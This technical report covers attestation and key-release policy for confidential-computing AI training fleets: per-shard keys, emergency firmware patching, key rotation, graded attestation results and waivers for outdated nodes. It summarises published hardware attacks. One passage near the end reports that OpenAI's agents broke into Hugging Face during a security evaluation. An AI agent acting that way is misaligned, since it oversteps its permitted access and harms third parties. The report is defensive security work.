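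Newer tools still leave the choice to the operator. Red Hat's *Configure*, a guide to its build of Trustee, describes a testing profile that allows all requests and a production profile that enforces access rules. The list of reference values starts empty. After the operator changes it, the update may take several minutes to reach the whole system, so a mass restart in that time could run under the old list.

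### A separate key for each part of the model

With separate keys, a node that holds one of 16 parts receives only the key for that part. Trustee can store the keys separately because each secret has a path with three segments, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains. The operator could use the segments for the run, the part number and the training step.

Deciding which node may have which key is harder. Trustee can read init-data, a set of values that the host supplies when a guest boots and that the hardware includes in the evidence. Confidential Containers suggests using it to give each guest an identifier or a workload class, and a part number would work the same way. But because the host chooses the init-data, a dishonest one could start one guest labelled as part 1, another as part 2, and so on, until it had collected all 16 keys.

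To prevent this, the operator has to tie each part to particular chips or keep a record of the keys that each chip has received. The documented inputs to Trustee's resource policy are the requested path and the attestation result, neither of which includes such a record. Tying parts to chips avoids the need for a record, but every hardware replacement then requires a policy change, possibly while the job waits.

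A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days, with each checkpoint split into 16 parts and a new key for every part, would need 34,560 keys. A key service can derive them from a master key instead of storing them all, but nodes still depend on the service at every restart. NVIDIA leaves it to the operator to make Trustee highly available. Red Hat's version of Trustee lets an administrator run several copies of the service.

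Changing how the training software divides the model also becomes harder, because some node has to read parts encrypted under several keys and write them in the new layout. The operator should do that work only on nodes with up-to-date firmware. Separate keys offer no benefit when each node holds the whole model, and little under sharded data parallelism, where the other nodes' weights pass through the compromised node anyway.

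### Keeping outdated nodes on less sensitive work

An operator can also accept outdated nodes but limit what they work on. The simplest way is to take them out of the main run and have them prepare public data or train small test models. Trustee's grades would allow this, since a resource policy could release a public-data key at the "warning" grade and require "affirming" for the weights. Red Hat's sample would need another rule, because it gives an outdated AMD node the same hardware result as an unrecognized one.

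Moving 200 of 2,000 nodes to other work removes a tenth of the run's computing power. The loss is slightly larger when counted in whole groups of 16, because the remaining 1,800 nodes make 112 groups with eight left over.

Grouping the outdated nodes within the run exposes less. Each of the 16 parts occupies 125 nodes, so 200 outdated nodes fit into two parts. With separate checkpoint and network keys, these nodes would hold an eighth of the weights. In a pipeline, the operator could choose parts from the middle, where nodes receive intermediate results instead of the training text, although an attacker might still recover some text from those results. The scheduler must then keep the outdated nodes in those two parts after every crash and replace failed nodes elsewhere with spares that have current firmware.

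Cluster software can handle the scheduling but shouldn't enforce the restriction. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a tool that uses node labels to decide where to install the confidential-computing components. A host administrator may be able to change a label, so the key service has to check the node's version and its assigned work before it releases a key. NVIDIA's tool doesn't clear running jobs from a node, so the fleet operator has to do that before switching the node's GPUs into or out of confidential mode.

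## Emergency patches in the middle of a run

An urgent flaw can appear at any point in a run that lasts weeks. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its confidential virtual machines report CPU firmware flaws on 10 February, 14 April and 11 August 2026. Any 90-day run that began between 1 January and 11 August included at least one of those dates, unless it started in roughly the four weeks after 14 April.

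The right response depends on whether the verifier can still trust a vulnerable node's evidence and whether a fix exists. With the Intel flaws of February 2026, outdated nodes still reported their versions correctly, and a new TDX module fixed the flaws. A flaw that AMD disclosed in 2025 could let a server misreport its own version, so the fix also had to make the evidence trustworthy again. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 extracts the keys that sign evidence, and no firmware update prevents it.

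These accounts are based on vendor bulletins, a public mailing list and press reports. Operators have published little about emergency patching of attested training fleets, so the comparison of responses uses the 2,000-node example and its assumptions.

### Exposed memory, reliable evidence

On 10 February 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed six flaws in the TDX module as INTEL-SA-01397. Four can leak information and one can crash the system. The most serious, which Intel scores at 8.4 out of 10 and rates as low in attack complexity, gives a privileged attacker on the host more power over the guest. Researchers at Google found five of the six. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, one of the five lets the host fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and the other four leak the TDX module's protected memory.

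On 5th-generation Xeon, the flaws affect module 1.5.20 and earlier. A node running these versions can leak its guest's secrets, but nothing in Intel's advisory suggests that it can pass for a patched node. The loader accepts only modules that Intel signed, so the host can't relabel an old release as a new one. The operator can therefore find the exposed nodes from their quotes, update them, and confirm the repair from new quotes. On hosts that support runtime updates, the operator can do this without stopping the job.

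New quotes don't show whether anyone read a guest's memory before the update. Google reported no evidence of active exploitation among its own confidential-computing customers, but that finding doesn't cover other operators' fleets.

Google had a head start because it had been working on the flaws with Intel since 2025. Its bulletin of 10 February says it has applied all the relevant fixes, but Google Cloud's release notes of the same date say the problem is still "being addressed". Customers who needed to be certain that day had to check the module version in their own attestation quotes.

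On 11 August, 182 days later, Intel disclosed module flaws that affect release 1.5.24, which had fixed the February flaws. Google's August bulletin covers six Intel advisories together and warns that a privileged host could bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. On the first day, an operator couldn't tell from the bulletin which flaw affected attestation or which part of the evidence to doubt. The cautious course is to treat evidence from affected nodes as unreliable until the vendor clarifies this.

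### A server that can misreport its version

AMD's processors should accept a microcode update only if AMD signed it. Researchers at Google found that the signature check used an insecure hash function, so a host administrator could load forged microcode. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a message to the oss-security mailing list, reproduces Google's advisory. Google forged updates for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors and warned that an attacker could use the flaw against SEV-SNP guests. Google's public demonstration only made the random-number instruction always return 4, with a flag marking the value as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it.

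AMD rates the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, as high severity and describes it in bulletin AMD-SB-3019. In April 2025, AMD added the newer Zen 5 processors to the list of affected products.

Microcode controls how the processor cores carry out instructions. In the same mailing-list thread, Bachmeyer (2025) asked how a guest could trust its own attestation check if the attacker controlled both the hypervisor and the microcode. Part of the answer is that AMD's security processor signs the report and a verifier on another machine checks it, so the guest doesn't have to judge itself. But the report also includes the cores' microcode version. If forged microcode supplies a false version number, the verifier receives a validly signed report containing that false number.

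AMD therefore changed the contents of attestation reports as well as the microcode. The new microcode checks updates with a secure hash function. According to Google's later write-up, which Solar Designer quotes, AMD paired this with a security processor update that installs the new check before the cores can try to load a tampered patch. AMD also requires new SNP firmware on some platforms "to support SEV-SNP attestation". AMD's bulletin doesn't explain why. The likely purpose is to give verifiers a number that forged microcode alone can't fake, since a server with only the old firmware can't sign as the new one.

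A policy therefore needs minimums for both the firmware SVN and the microcode version. The SVN makes the microcode version more believable, and the microcode version shows whether the cores have the new check. A server can easily end up with only one of the two updates. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* explains that its package updates the SEV firmware, but the complete fix needs a BIOS from the server maker. The Red Hat server with SNP firmware 24 and microcode 213 appears to be partly updated in this way.

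The minimums also differ between processors. The last column assumes that the microcode SVN is the last byte of the revision on every model, as it is on Milan.

| Processor | SNP firmware SVN | Microcode revision | Microcode SVN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 24 | 0x0A0011DB | 219 |
| Milan-X | 24 | 0x0A001244 | 68 |
| Genoa | 23 | 0x0A101154 | 84 |
| Genoa-X | 23 | 0x0A10124F | 79 |
| Bergamo and Siena | 23 | 0x0AA00219 | 25 |

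SNP firmware 23 includes the fix on Genoa but not on Milan. A fleet-wide minimum of 23 would therefore admit unpatched Milan nodes, while a minimum of 24 would reject patched Genoa nodes. Google Cloud tells its customers to look for boot loader 4, SNP firmware 24 and microcode 219, which are Milan values. Copying them into a Genoa policy would lock out patched servers during an emergency.

#### Why old evidence can't clear a node

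After the disclosure, an operator can use its verification logs to identify nodes that lacked the new firmware, but not to determine which of those nodes were compromised. A healthy server and one with forged microcode could have reported identical versions in genuinely signed reports. The operator therefore has to treat every node that lacked the new firmware as suspect.

To clear a node, the operator installs the new BIOS, reboots the server, starts a new guest and checks new evidence against both minimums. The reboot removes any forged microcode, because microcode updates are lost when a processor resets, and the new check guards against another forged update. Loading microcode on a running server to avoid the reboot is unsafe. AMD warns that on a BIOS older than a stated release, trying to load microcode newer than the listed versions causes a processor fault.

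A new attack can force operators to patch in the middle of a run. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes two attacks that expose data in SEV-SNP guests. One of them, Mior, also lets a rogue host change guest memory and forge attestation reports. An operator with affected servers needs a version number that only repaired machines can present, and a passing report without that number doesn't show that a node is safe.

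### TEE.fail and physical attacks

TEE.fail, an attack disclosed by academic researchers on 28 October 2025, requires physical access to a server to attach a device that records traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device costs less than $1,000 to build, and the researchers extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, sometimes including attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status".

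The researchers also used stolen keys against NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing to run AI workloads outside any protected environment. In a training fleet, a key service fooled this way would send the checkpoint key to the attacker.

The processor makers don't plan to change their products in response. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Part of the problem for NVIDIA is the link between the GPU and the CPU beside it, because a genuine GPU can pass its own check while the CPU evidence is forged. NVIDIA's Nertney and Gilson still considered this link an open problem the following June.

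Physical attacks have since become cheaper. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which needs software control of a server and brief physical access to install a device costing under $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack gave the researchers full control of TDX guests and let them forge attestation, but had a more limited effect on SEV-SNP. The researchers consider a simple software patch infeasible, and Intel and AMD again place the attack outside their threat models.

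Version rules can't separate safe nodes from unsafe ones here, but the verifier can compare the chip's identity in the evidence with an inventory of processors in the operator's own data centres. This stops an attacker from using a key stolen from a server elsewhere, but not a key stolen from one of the operator's chips before the operator bought it.

Elod raises that problem in a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, noting that someone could extract a key months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand processor. Elod asks Intel how to restore trust in such a chip, whether this requires a full TCB recovery, and whether a physical audit followed by locking the machine away would be enough. The thread shows no reply.

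Raising the required firmware version blocks a key stolen at an older version, but an attacker who can return to the server can extract the new key too. The damage could be wider if a cloud provider with AMD servers uses the shared VLEK, because an attacker who extracted that key could sign attestation reports for any of the provider's servers at that version.

### From disclosure to a stricter policy

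An operator can't raise the minimum version for its whole fleet on the day a flaw is disclosed unless the fix is already installed. The AMD microcode flaw shows how long each stage can take.

| Date | Event | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD | 131 before |
| 13 December 2024 | AMD releases the fixed firmware package for Milan to server makers | 52 before |
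| 17 December 2024 | By Google's account, AMD gives its customers the fix under embargo | 48 before |
| 21 January 2025 | A member of Google's team reports that a manufacturer has leaked the patch, in a BIOS release for a desktop motherboard | 13 before |
| 3 February 2025 | Google and AMD disclose the flaw, and Google Cloud announces that it has applied the fixes | 0 |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes details and tools | 30 after |
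| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds Zen 5 to the affected products | 63 after |
| 10 June 2025 | MiTAC Computing, a server maker, dates its notice of the flaw | 127 after |

Server makers warned their customers at very different times. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3019, February 2025* (2025) lists the BIOS versions with the fix for each generation of its motherboards. MiTAC Computing's notice came four months after disclosure, although the fixed BIOS may have been ready earlier. The operating system's supplier can't do much to shorten the wait. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161*, the company has little or no control over such vendor firmware and in most cases only passes it on.

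Google delayed the technical details to give users time to re-establish trust in their confidential workloads, which left operators 30 days. Suppose a server maker delivers the BIOS on 17 February, two weeks after disclosure, and the operator finishes testing it on 20 February. Updating its 2,000 nodes in waves at ordinary restarts takes about another 12 days, so the operator can raise its minimums on 4 March, one day before the tools become public. If the BIOS had arrived only on 10 June, the fleet would have run unpatched for at least 97 days after the tools became public.

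The testing stage should include the verifier as well as the node. In October 2025, a firmware update on Google Cloud moved SEV-SNP guests to version 4 of the attestation report, and Google Cloud warned that software written for version 3 might break. A verifier that can't read the new format would reject every patched node and keep accepting the unpatched ones. Running evidence from one updated server through the production verifier would reveal this problem before the first wave.

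Intel's February 2026 flaws had a much shorter timeline. The disclosure and the early collateral came on the same day, and module 1.5.24 contained the fix. Operators using the standard collateral still need their own rule to require the new module, because that collateral won't enforce it until February 2027.

### Four responses

#### Stopping the run

Once the fix is ready and tested, stopping the whole job is often the quickest way to remove a serious flaw. In the 2,000-node example, a planned stop takes 55 minutes and uses about 1,800 node-hours. A full stop also suits the AMD case, because every node needs a reboot anyway and the operator can't tell which nodes are clean.

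Stopping before the fix exists loses 48,000 node-hours a day, so waiting two weeks for a BIOS would lose 672,000 node-hours, more than 360 times the loss from the planned stop. Stopping early makes sense if the operator has signs of an attack in progress, or if losing the weights would be much worse than losing two weeks. The operator also has to shut down the guests and erase the GPUs' memory, since a paused guest still holds its keys and weights.

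#### Draining nodes in waves

Draining a few nodes at a time keeps the run going, but the unpatched nodes can still leak secrets until they are patched, possibly for a week or more. If the flaw makes attestation evidence unreliable, the operator should patch and re-attest the spares first, or it will replace one suspect node with another.

The order of the waves also matters if the operator trusts some hosts more than others. Exploiting the Intel and AMD flaws requires privileged access to the host, so rented servers, where the tenant doesn't control that access, should be patched before servers that the operator's own staff run under close supervision.

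#### Tightening the policy at the next restart

This lets nodes already in the job keep training, but on a large run the next restart may be only hours away. The job then can't resume if there are too few spares to replace the unpatched nodes.

The operator can enforce the stricter policy once there are fewer unpatched nodes than free, patched spares. To see when that happens, the operator can run the stricter policy alongside the old one and record its verdicts without enforcing them. This also reveals mistakes, such as a Milan minimum applied to Genoa nodes, before they cause harm.

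#### Continuing with other safeguards

No patch exists for physical attacks such as TEE.fail, so the operator has to rely on controls outside the firmware. It can restrict and record access to the server room, inspect machines after maintenance, check chips against its inventory and refuse processors of unknown history. A tenant in a rented data centre cannot verify most of these controls, so it has to trust the provider or keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.

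Until a fix for a flaw is ready, the operator can use temporary safeguards. It can withdraw administrator accounts that nobody needs during the run, block firmware changes outside approved maintenance, and keep encrypted checkpoints where host administrators can't copy them. None of these measures stops an intruder who already controls a host.

The table gives a default for each case, assuming there are no signs of an actual attack.

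| Response | Intel TDX module, February 2026 | AMD microcode, 2025 | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Unnecessary on hosts with runtime updates | Best once the BIOS is tested | Little benefit without evidence of tampering |
| Drain in waves | Use where the host needs a reboot | Acceptable if it ends before attack tools become public | No benefit |
| Tighten at the next restart | After the module updates | After the BIOS updates, with both minimums | Add an inventory check instead of a version rule |
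| Continue with safeguards | Until the update finishes | Until the BIOS arrives | Main option |

#### If the urgent fix is for a GPU

The cases above all concern CPUs, and a GPU emergency would leave fewer choices. A driver fix would normally require a full stop, with every node restarting at once on a new guest image. A tenant would have to wait for its provider to install a VBIOS fix.

NVIDIA could also revoke the flawed release's manifest before the operator is ready. An operator that learns of a serious GPU flaw should therefore check the manifest's status before the next restart and, if possible, have the replacement image ready.

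### Rotating keys after exposure

Rejecting a node stops it from getting new keys, but the node, or an attacker who copied its memory, still has any earlier keys. The operator therefore has to replace the exposed keys.

Patching has to come first. If the operator issues new keys while vulnerable nodes are still in the job, those nodes receive the new keys too, and it will have to rotate again. A safe order is:

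1. From the key service's log, the operator lists every key released to nodes with the flaw. If an attacker may have forged evidence, it also looks for releases to chips that aren't in its inventory.
2. It updates the nodes and checks new evidence from each.
3. It creates new keys for checkpoints, training data and traffic between nodes, and sets the policy to release them only to repaired nodes.
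4. It restarts the job with the new network keys. The nodes use the old checkpoint key once more to load the last checkpoint, then save a new one under the new key.
5. It encrypts the older checkpoints and data it wants to keep again, under new keys, and deletes the old copies.
6. It tells the key service to stop releasing the old keys.
7. It replaces any other secrets the guests held, such as storage passwords.

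The fifth step doesn't have to stop training, because patched spares can do the work. If the operator keeps 100 terabytes of checkpoints and data and can process 10 gigabytes a second, the step takes a little under three hours.

Many storage systems encrypt each file with its own key and then encrypt those file keys with a master key. Replacing only the master key takes seconds because the files don't change. But if a compromised node received the file keys, the attacker can still open the files with them, so the operator has to encrypt the files again with new keys.

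Even then, rotation protects only what the attacker hasn't copied. If someone already has both an old checkpoint and its key, deleting the operator's copy doesn't help. The operator has to assume that the attacker has that version of the model and decide whether the rest of the run is still worth protecting. It usually is, because later checkpoints are normally better.

The operator also has to choose how far back to go when replacing keys. For the AMD flaw, a strict rule would replace every key that an unpatched node had ever received, because the flaw was present long before Google found it. A looser rule might start on 21 January 2025, when Google's researcher reported the leaked patch, since attackers could study it from about then. Google had found no evidence of exploitation when it disclosed the flaw, which gives the looser rule some support. But replacing keys is a small disruption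 compared with the harm from a stolen model, so the strict rule is the better default for checkpoints and data still in use.

This procedure doesn't cover the processor's own signing key, because the operator can't replace that key directly. If someone may have extracted it, the operator can move the processor to a newer firmware version and reject the old one. If there is no newer version, the operator should remove the processor from its inventory and replace it.

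## Accepting older or partly verified nodes

A strict policy can leave a whole job waiting for one node, so operators need ways to admit nodes that don't meet it. Some exceptions are deliberate, such as a waiver signed by a manager. Others come from how the policy is written, and the operator may not know about them.

The description of attestation results below is based on IETF drafts and documentation for Intel's and Confidential Containers' verifiers. Most of the evidence on what goes wrong comes from one academic study of two deployed systems, a blockchain and a film player. Operators of training fleets have published little about the exceptions they grant.

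### Routes to partial acceptance

| Route | How the node gets in | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | The policy accepts an outdated version until a fixed date | Whether anyone has used the known flaw on this node |
| Waiver | A person admits a named node that fails the policy | The same, plus anything the waived check would have found |
| No reference value | The verifier skips a measurement that it can't compare | Which code that part runs |
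| Cached result | The key service reuses an earlier verdict | Whether the node or the policy has changed since |
| Accept on error | The check doesn't finish, and the software carries on | Everything the check covers |

A grace period covers every node on a given version, so nobody has to look at individual machines, while a waiver covers named nodes and requires someone to take responsibility for each one.

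Vendors leave some reference values unpublished. NVIDIA appears to do this for several parts of its GPU trays, and software from other suppliers can lack them too. To get a trustworthy value, someone has to audit the source code, compile it and compare the hashes. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether third parties can reproduce builds of software for confidential hardware, describes this work as slow and too technical for most end users.

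Cached attestation results are useful in a mass restart, when thousands of nodes need a verdict at once. They go stale because the firmware can change after the check, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* points out that nothing alerts the guest when it does. The operator has to choose a maximum age for a cached result, because the IETF's draft on attestation results doesn't define how results expire. The draft does advise clearing them when a reboot breaks a connection they depend on.

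Operators may want to accept nodes when verification returns an error, because an outage at a vendor's service could otherwise stop the fleet. According to NVIDIA, Trustee by default denies requests from clients that haven't presented valid evidence. An operator can undo that protection with a launch script that falls back to a stored key when the key service doesn't answer.

### Graded results

A yes-or-no result does not distinguish a genuine server that is one release behind from a forged one. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz et al., 2026) defines a graded alternative, in which the verifier can judge up to eight aspects of a machine separately, including its identity, configuration, hardware and running programs. It gives each aspect a number that falls into one of four tiers.

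| Tier | Meaning | Standard values | Values for private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | The verifier vouches for this aspect | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | The verifier warns about this aspect | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | The verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in this respect | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |
| None | The verifier makes no claim | −1, 0 and 1 | Not applicable |

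The hardware aspect, which includes firmware, separates the cases that matter in a mixed fleet. A value of 2 means that the hardware and firmware are genuine and supported. A value of 32 means that they are genuine but have known vulnerabilities, which fits a node that has missed a security release. A value of 96 means that the verifier recognises the hardware but considers it untrustworthy, and 97 means that it doesn't recognise hardware that it should.

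If several values fit, the verifier must use one from the worst tier. One minor flaw and five serious ones can therefore both give 32, so a rule that accepts every 32 accepts flaws nobody has considered. The verifier can attach more detail, and the draft recommends linking it to the aspect it explains.

A training node also needs a result for each GPU. IETF's *EAR* (2026), a draft format for delivering these results, includes an optional overall status for a machine with several parts, which can be no better than the worst status among those parts. If the CPU and seven GPUs are rated "affirming" and the eighth GPU is rated "warning", the node's overall status is at best "warning".

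#### From grades to decisions

Voit and colleagues suggest that the relying party list the aspects that must be affirming and those that disqualify a machine if contraindicated, and ignore the rest. An outdated node with a hardware value of 32, which is neither affirming nor contraindicated, fails if hardware is on the mandatory list but passes if it is only on the disqualifying list.

A policy that only rejects contraindicated nodes also accepts a node when the verifier malfunctions or can't interpret its GPU evidence. The draft assigns these cases −1 and 1, which both belong to the "none" tier. A rule that rejects values of 96 or more would also admit −100, which is contraindicated. Policies should check the tier and list the results they accept.

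The documentation of existing software is inconsistent. Confidential Containers describes a sample Trustee policy as admitting evidence that is "not contraindicated", but the code requires "affirming", so it would reject a node with a warning, contrary to the description. Another sample policy requires a value of exactly 2 for running programs, described as a check of what loaded during boot. In the May 2026 draft, 2 covers loading during and after boot, while 3 covers boot alone. A verifier that follows the draft and checks only the boot would therefore return 3, and the sample policy would reject the node.

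Intel's Trust Authority uses Intel's own status labels instead of the four tiers. Its newer policy format can evaluate CPU and GPU evidence together, according to Intel, so an operator could accept an older VBIOS only on nodes with current CPU firmware.

In Intel's sample policy with a seven-month limit, a node passes if its status is acceptable or its TCB level is recent enough, but according to the comment above the code, both conditions must hold. Changing the code to match the comment would remove the grace period entirely. The published code also has a weakness, because the date rule doesn't check the status. A node with both outdated firmware and a wrong hardware setting passes if its TCB level is less than seven months old.

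The draft is also unfinished. The May 2026 version expires on 19 November 2026, and its section on security considerations contains only placeholder text.

### The case for leniency

Intel writes that a relying party may need to accept outdated firmware "within well-defined limits" to keep its business running. It says statuses other than UpToDate are relatively common just after a recovery.

Refusing a single node can be expensive. Suppose a server in the 2,000-node job fails, the only spare has outdated firmware, and a patched one will take six hours to prepare. If the verifier rejects the spare, the job loses about 12,000 node-hours, or about $192,000 with eight GPUs per node and an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

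Updating quickly is also risky. NVIDIA's 1.6.0 bundle could make a GPU drop off the server's internal bus, and its GB300 release 1.0.6 left nodes with certain memory modules unable to boot without a patch. A fleet that installed every release on the first day would have hit each fault on all the affected nodes at once.

Many flaws also require an attacker to have access that the operator can restrict, such as administrator rights on the host or physical access to the server. A laboratory with locked server rooms and few administrators can reasonably decide that spending a week on firmware with a known flaw is safer than spending it on an untested BIOS.

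Strict operators have a good answer to the argument about lost node-hours. The six-hour wait happened because no patched spare was ready, and keeping ten extra patched spares idle for a 90-day run would use 21,600 node-hours, less than two such waits would lose. They can also point out that attestation protects the weights when access controls fail or an administrator is the attacker, so a waiver that relies on those controls gives up this protection on the machine that needs it most.

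### The case for strictness

Waivers accumulate unless they are removed. If an operator grants five a week and none expires, about 64 nodes hold one by the end of a 90-day run. If each expires after 14 days, the number of nodes with waivers levels off at ten. Old waivers do more harm than new ones, because attackers have had longer to study the flaws and the engineer who knew the reason for the waiver may have left the project.

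The person who asks for a waiver is often the one most affected by the delay. A manager who has to finish a run by a certain date sees idle GPUs immediately, but may never find out that someone copied the weights. If that manager can also approve waivers, the decision will usually favour the schedule, even if the manager is honest.

Even if 99% of a fleet's nodes are current, an attacker who can find the other 1% can also choose to target them, and under shared keys one such node can expose the whole run. The waiver list would help an attacker find them because it names the machines with known flaws, so the operator should restrict who can read it.

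Supporters of leniency can accept all of this and still want waivers. An expiry date limits how many waivers accumulate, an approver outside the training team removes the conflict of interest, and an inventory of approved chips stops outsiders from bringing in their own vulnerable machines. An attacker who already controls a host in the fleet remains a threat, but separate keys for each part of the model can limit what that attacker gains.

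### Two systems that admitted vulnerable machines

The best public evidence comes from Intel's older SGX enclaves. *SoK* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) examined two commercial systems that released secrets to attested machines. Secret Network admitted vulnerable machines because Intel's service still reported them as trusted. The film player PowerDVD knowingly accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date.

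#### Secret Network

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps transactions private. All its nodes hold the same master secret, the consensus seed, from which they derive the keys for every transaction. When a machine wanted to join, it sent its evidence to Intel's attestation service and published the signed verdict on the blockchain. Existing nodes checked the verdict and the new machine's code, then encrypted the seed to a key the machine had just generated. Anyone with a suitable computer could join this way.

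On 9 August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that lets an attacker read data from enclaves on some Intel processors. Many in the Secret community thought the network was safe because its documentation required a server feature that none of the processors in the original research had. Van Schaik and colleagues found a processor with both the feature and the flaw, and bought an HPE server that used it. Intel's service still rated that server as trusted, so the network gave it the seed.

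The researchers then paused the enclave while it was unlocking its stored copy of the seed. ÆPIC Leak exposed only fragments of the expanded encryption key, but the parts of that key depend on one another, so the researchers could calculate the rest and decrypt the seed. They also extracted the key the server used to sign its attestation evidence. To protect users, they decrypted only their own transactions on the live network.

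SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, sets out what followed.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | Researchers disclose ÆPIC Leak | 0 |
| 1 October | Van Schaik's team confirms that it works against Secret Network and tells the developers | 53 |
| 4 October | The developers stop all new registrations | 56 |
| 2 November | Processors without the flaw can join again | 85 |
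| 29 November | Intel starts enforcing the fix on some processors | 112 |

Intel originally planned to enforce the fix on 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. Even after it chose an earlier date, some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

The freeze couldn't remove the seed from machines that already had it. A node kept its copy on disk and didn't have to attest again after a reboot or upgrade, so an attacker who had joined before 4 October could extract the seed months later without contacting the network. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That figure excludes attackers who used an existing healthy node to encrypt the seed for a vulnerable machine, a method that left no registration on the blockchain.

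Nobody can tell whether anyone else stole the seed. A thief could read every private transaction since the chain began, although the flaw didn't let attackers alter the blockchain or take ordinary funds. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) reported on 30 November that the developers considered the issue resolved. By then they had stopped new vulnerable nodes from joining, but a new seed would protect only future transactions, and the network's design made the seed hard to change.

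The network has since faced attacks that need physical access to a server. Writing about two of them, WireTap and Battering Ram, Secret Network says that it had introduced mitigations in an earlier upgrade and that its users' data is safe.

One important difference is that strangers can't normally enrol their own machines in a training fleet. An operator that checks each chip against an inventory would have blocked the server that the researchers bought. But the checkpoint key is much like the consensus seed if every node receives the same one, and a dishonest administrator already has a machine inside the fleet.

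#### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs and uses SGX to hide the disc decryption keys from the PC's owner. Many owners will never install a BIOS update just to watch a film, so CyberLink sent the keys even to machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, which at that time meant the machine lacked the required fixes.

Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They wrote a short Python script that signed false evidence with the key, and ran CyberLink's key-downloading program outside any enclave. CyberLink's server accepted the evidence and sent the disc keys. The researchers then played a protected disc with other software on a Linux computer without SGX.

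The attackers used the outdated machine mainly to obtain a signing key. A training operator who waives this type of flaw may be admitting any computer the attacker copies the key to, so the waiver has to exclude flaws that can expose the key.

CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept outdated machines, and the researchers expected it to continue doing so. They suggested dividing customers into small groups with different disc keys, so that CyberLink could identify and revoke a leaked key.

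### Measured delays in BIOS fixes

Van Schaik and colleagues also measured how long PC and server makers took to publish BIOS updates for SGX flaws. They downloaded every BIOS release they could find from six makers and searched the files for the microcode that fixed six well-known flaws. For the median maker, the median delay after disclosure was 52 days. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125.

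If a 30-day grace period had started at disclosure, it would have ended before at least half of the median maker's products had a fix. At Lenovo's median delay, a whole 90-day training run could finish before the update appeared. An operator could instead start the grace period when the maker publishes the fix, but nodes from slow makers would then stay exposed for longer. A better rule combines a short period after publication with a final date counted from disclosure, after which an unpatched node needs a waiver.

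These delays cover only the time until a fix became available. The researchers couldn't see when owners installed the updates, and expected that many never did. They also assumed that every product that could receive a fix had received it by the end of the survey, so the results may look better than they were. The flaws date from 2018 to 2020 and the products include ordinary PCs, so makers of AI servers may be faster today.

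The same survey covered all microcode updates, including those with no security purpose. The median delay between a microcode release first appearing in any BIOS and reaching other products was 61 days for Intel and 98 days for AMD. Security fixes therefore seem to move somewhat faster than routine ones. By comparison, an earlier study cited in the survey found that software makers had a fix ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of flaws.

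### The August 2026 pauses

Developers sometimes stop training over a safety problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the riskier reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

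The pauses show that two leading developers will accept weeks of delay to part of their training when they consider a problem serious enough, although firmware wasn't the reason for either pause. It is therefore hard to argue that a planned 55-minute stop for a serious firmware flaw is out of the question.

The pauses don't show that either company would stop a run because of an outdated node. The July attack had already happened, whereas most firmware flaws are found before anyone is known to have used them. The pauses are also weak evidence about the cost of idle accelerators, because a developer that pauses one kind of training can give the GPUs other work, while a node can't do any work during a firmware update.

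### What a usable waiver contains

A waiver should be narrow enough for the key service to enforce without human judgement. The example below is for a spare node with TDX module 1.5.16 in a fleet whose policy requires 1.5.24.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Node | The chip's identity, as it appears in the evidence |
| Failed check | TDX module 1.5.16 instead of 1.5.24 |
| Known flaws | INTEL-SA-01314 and INTEL-SA-01397 |
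| Reason | No patched spare available for six hours |
| Requested by | The engineer on call for the training run |
| Approver | A named member of the security team |
| Expiry | 24 hours after approval |
| Affected secrets | The checkpoint key for part 7 of 16, and this node's network keys |
| Safeguards | No administrator logins on the host until the waiver expires |
| Log entry | Evidence, both verdicts, policy version and every key released |

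The approver should report to someone other than the owner of the training schedule. An approver must be reachable at night, because an engineer with 2,000 idle nodes may otherwise look for a way around the policy. The operator can also cap open waivers, for example at ten. If 200 nodes need waivers, the operator is changing its policy and should review that as a policy change.

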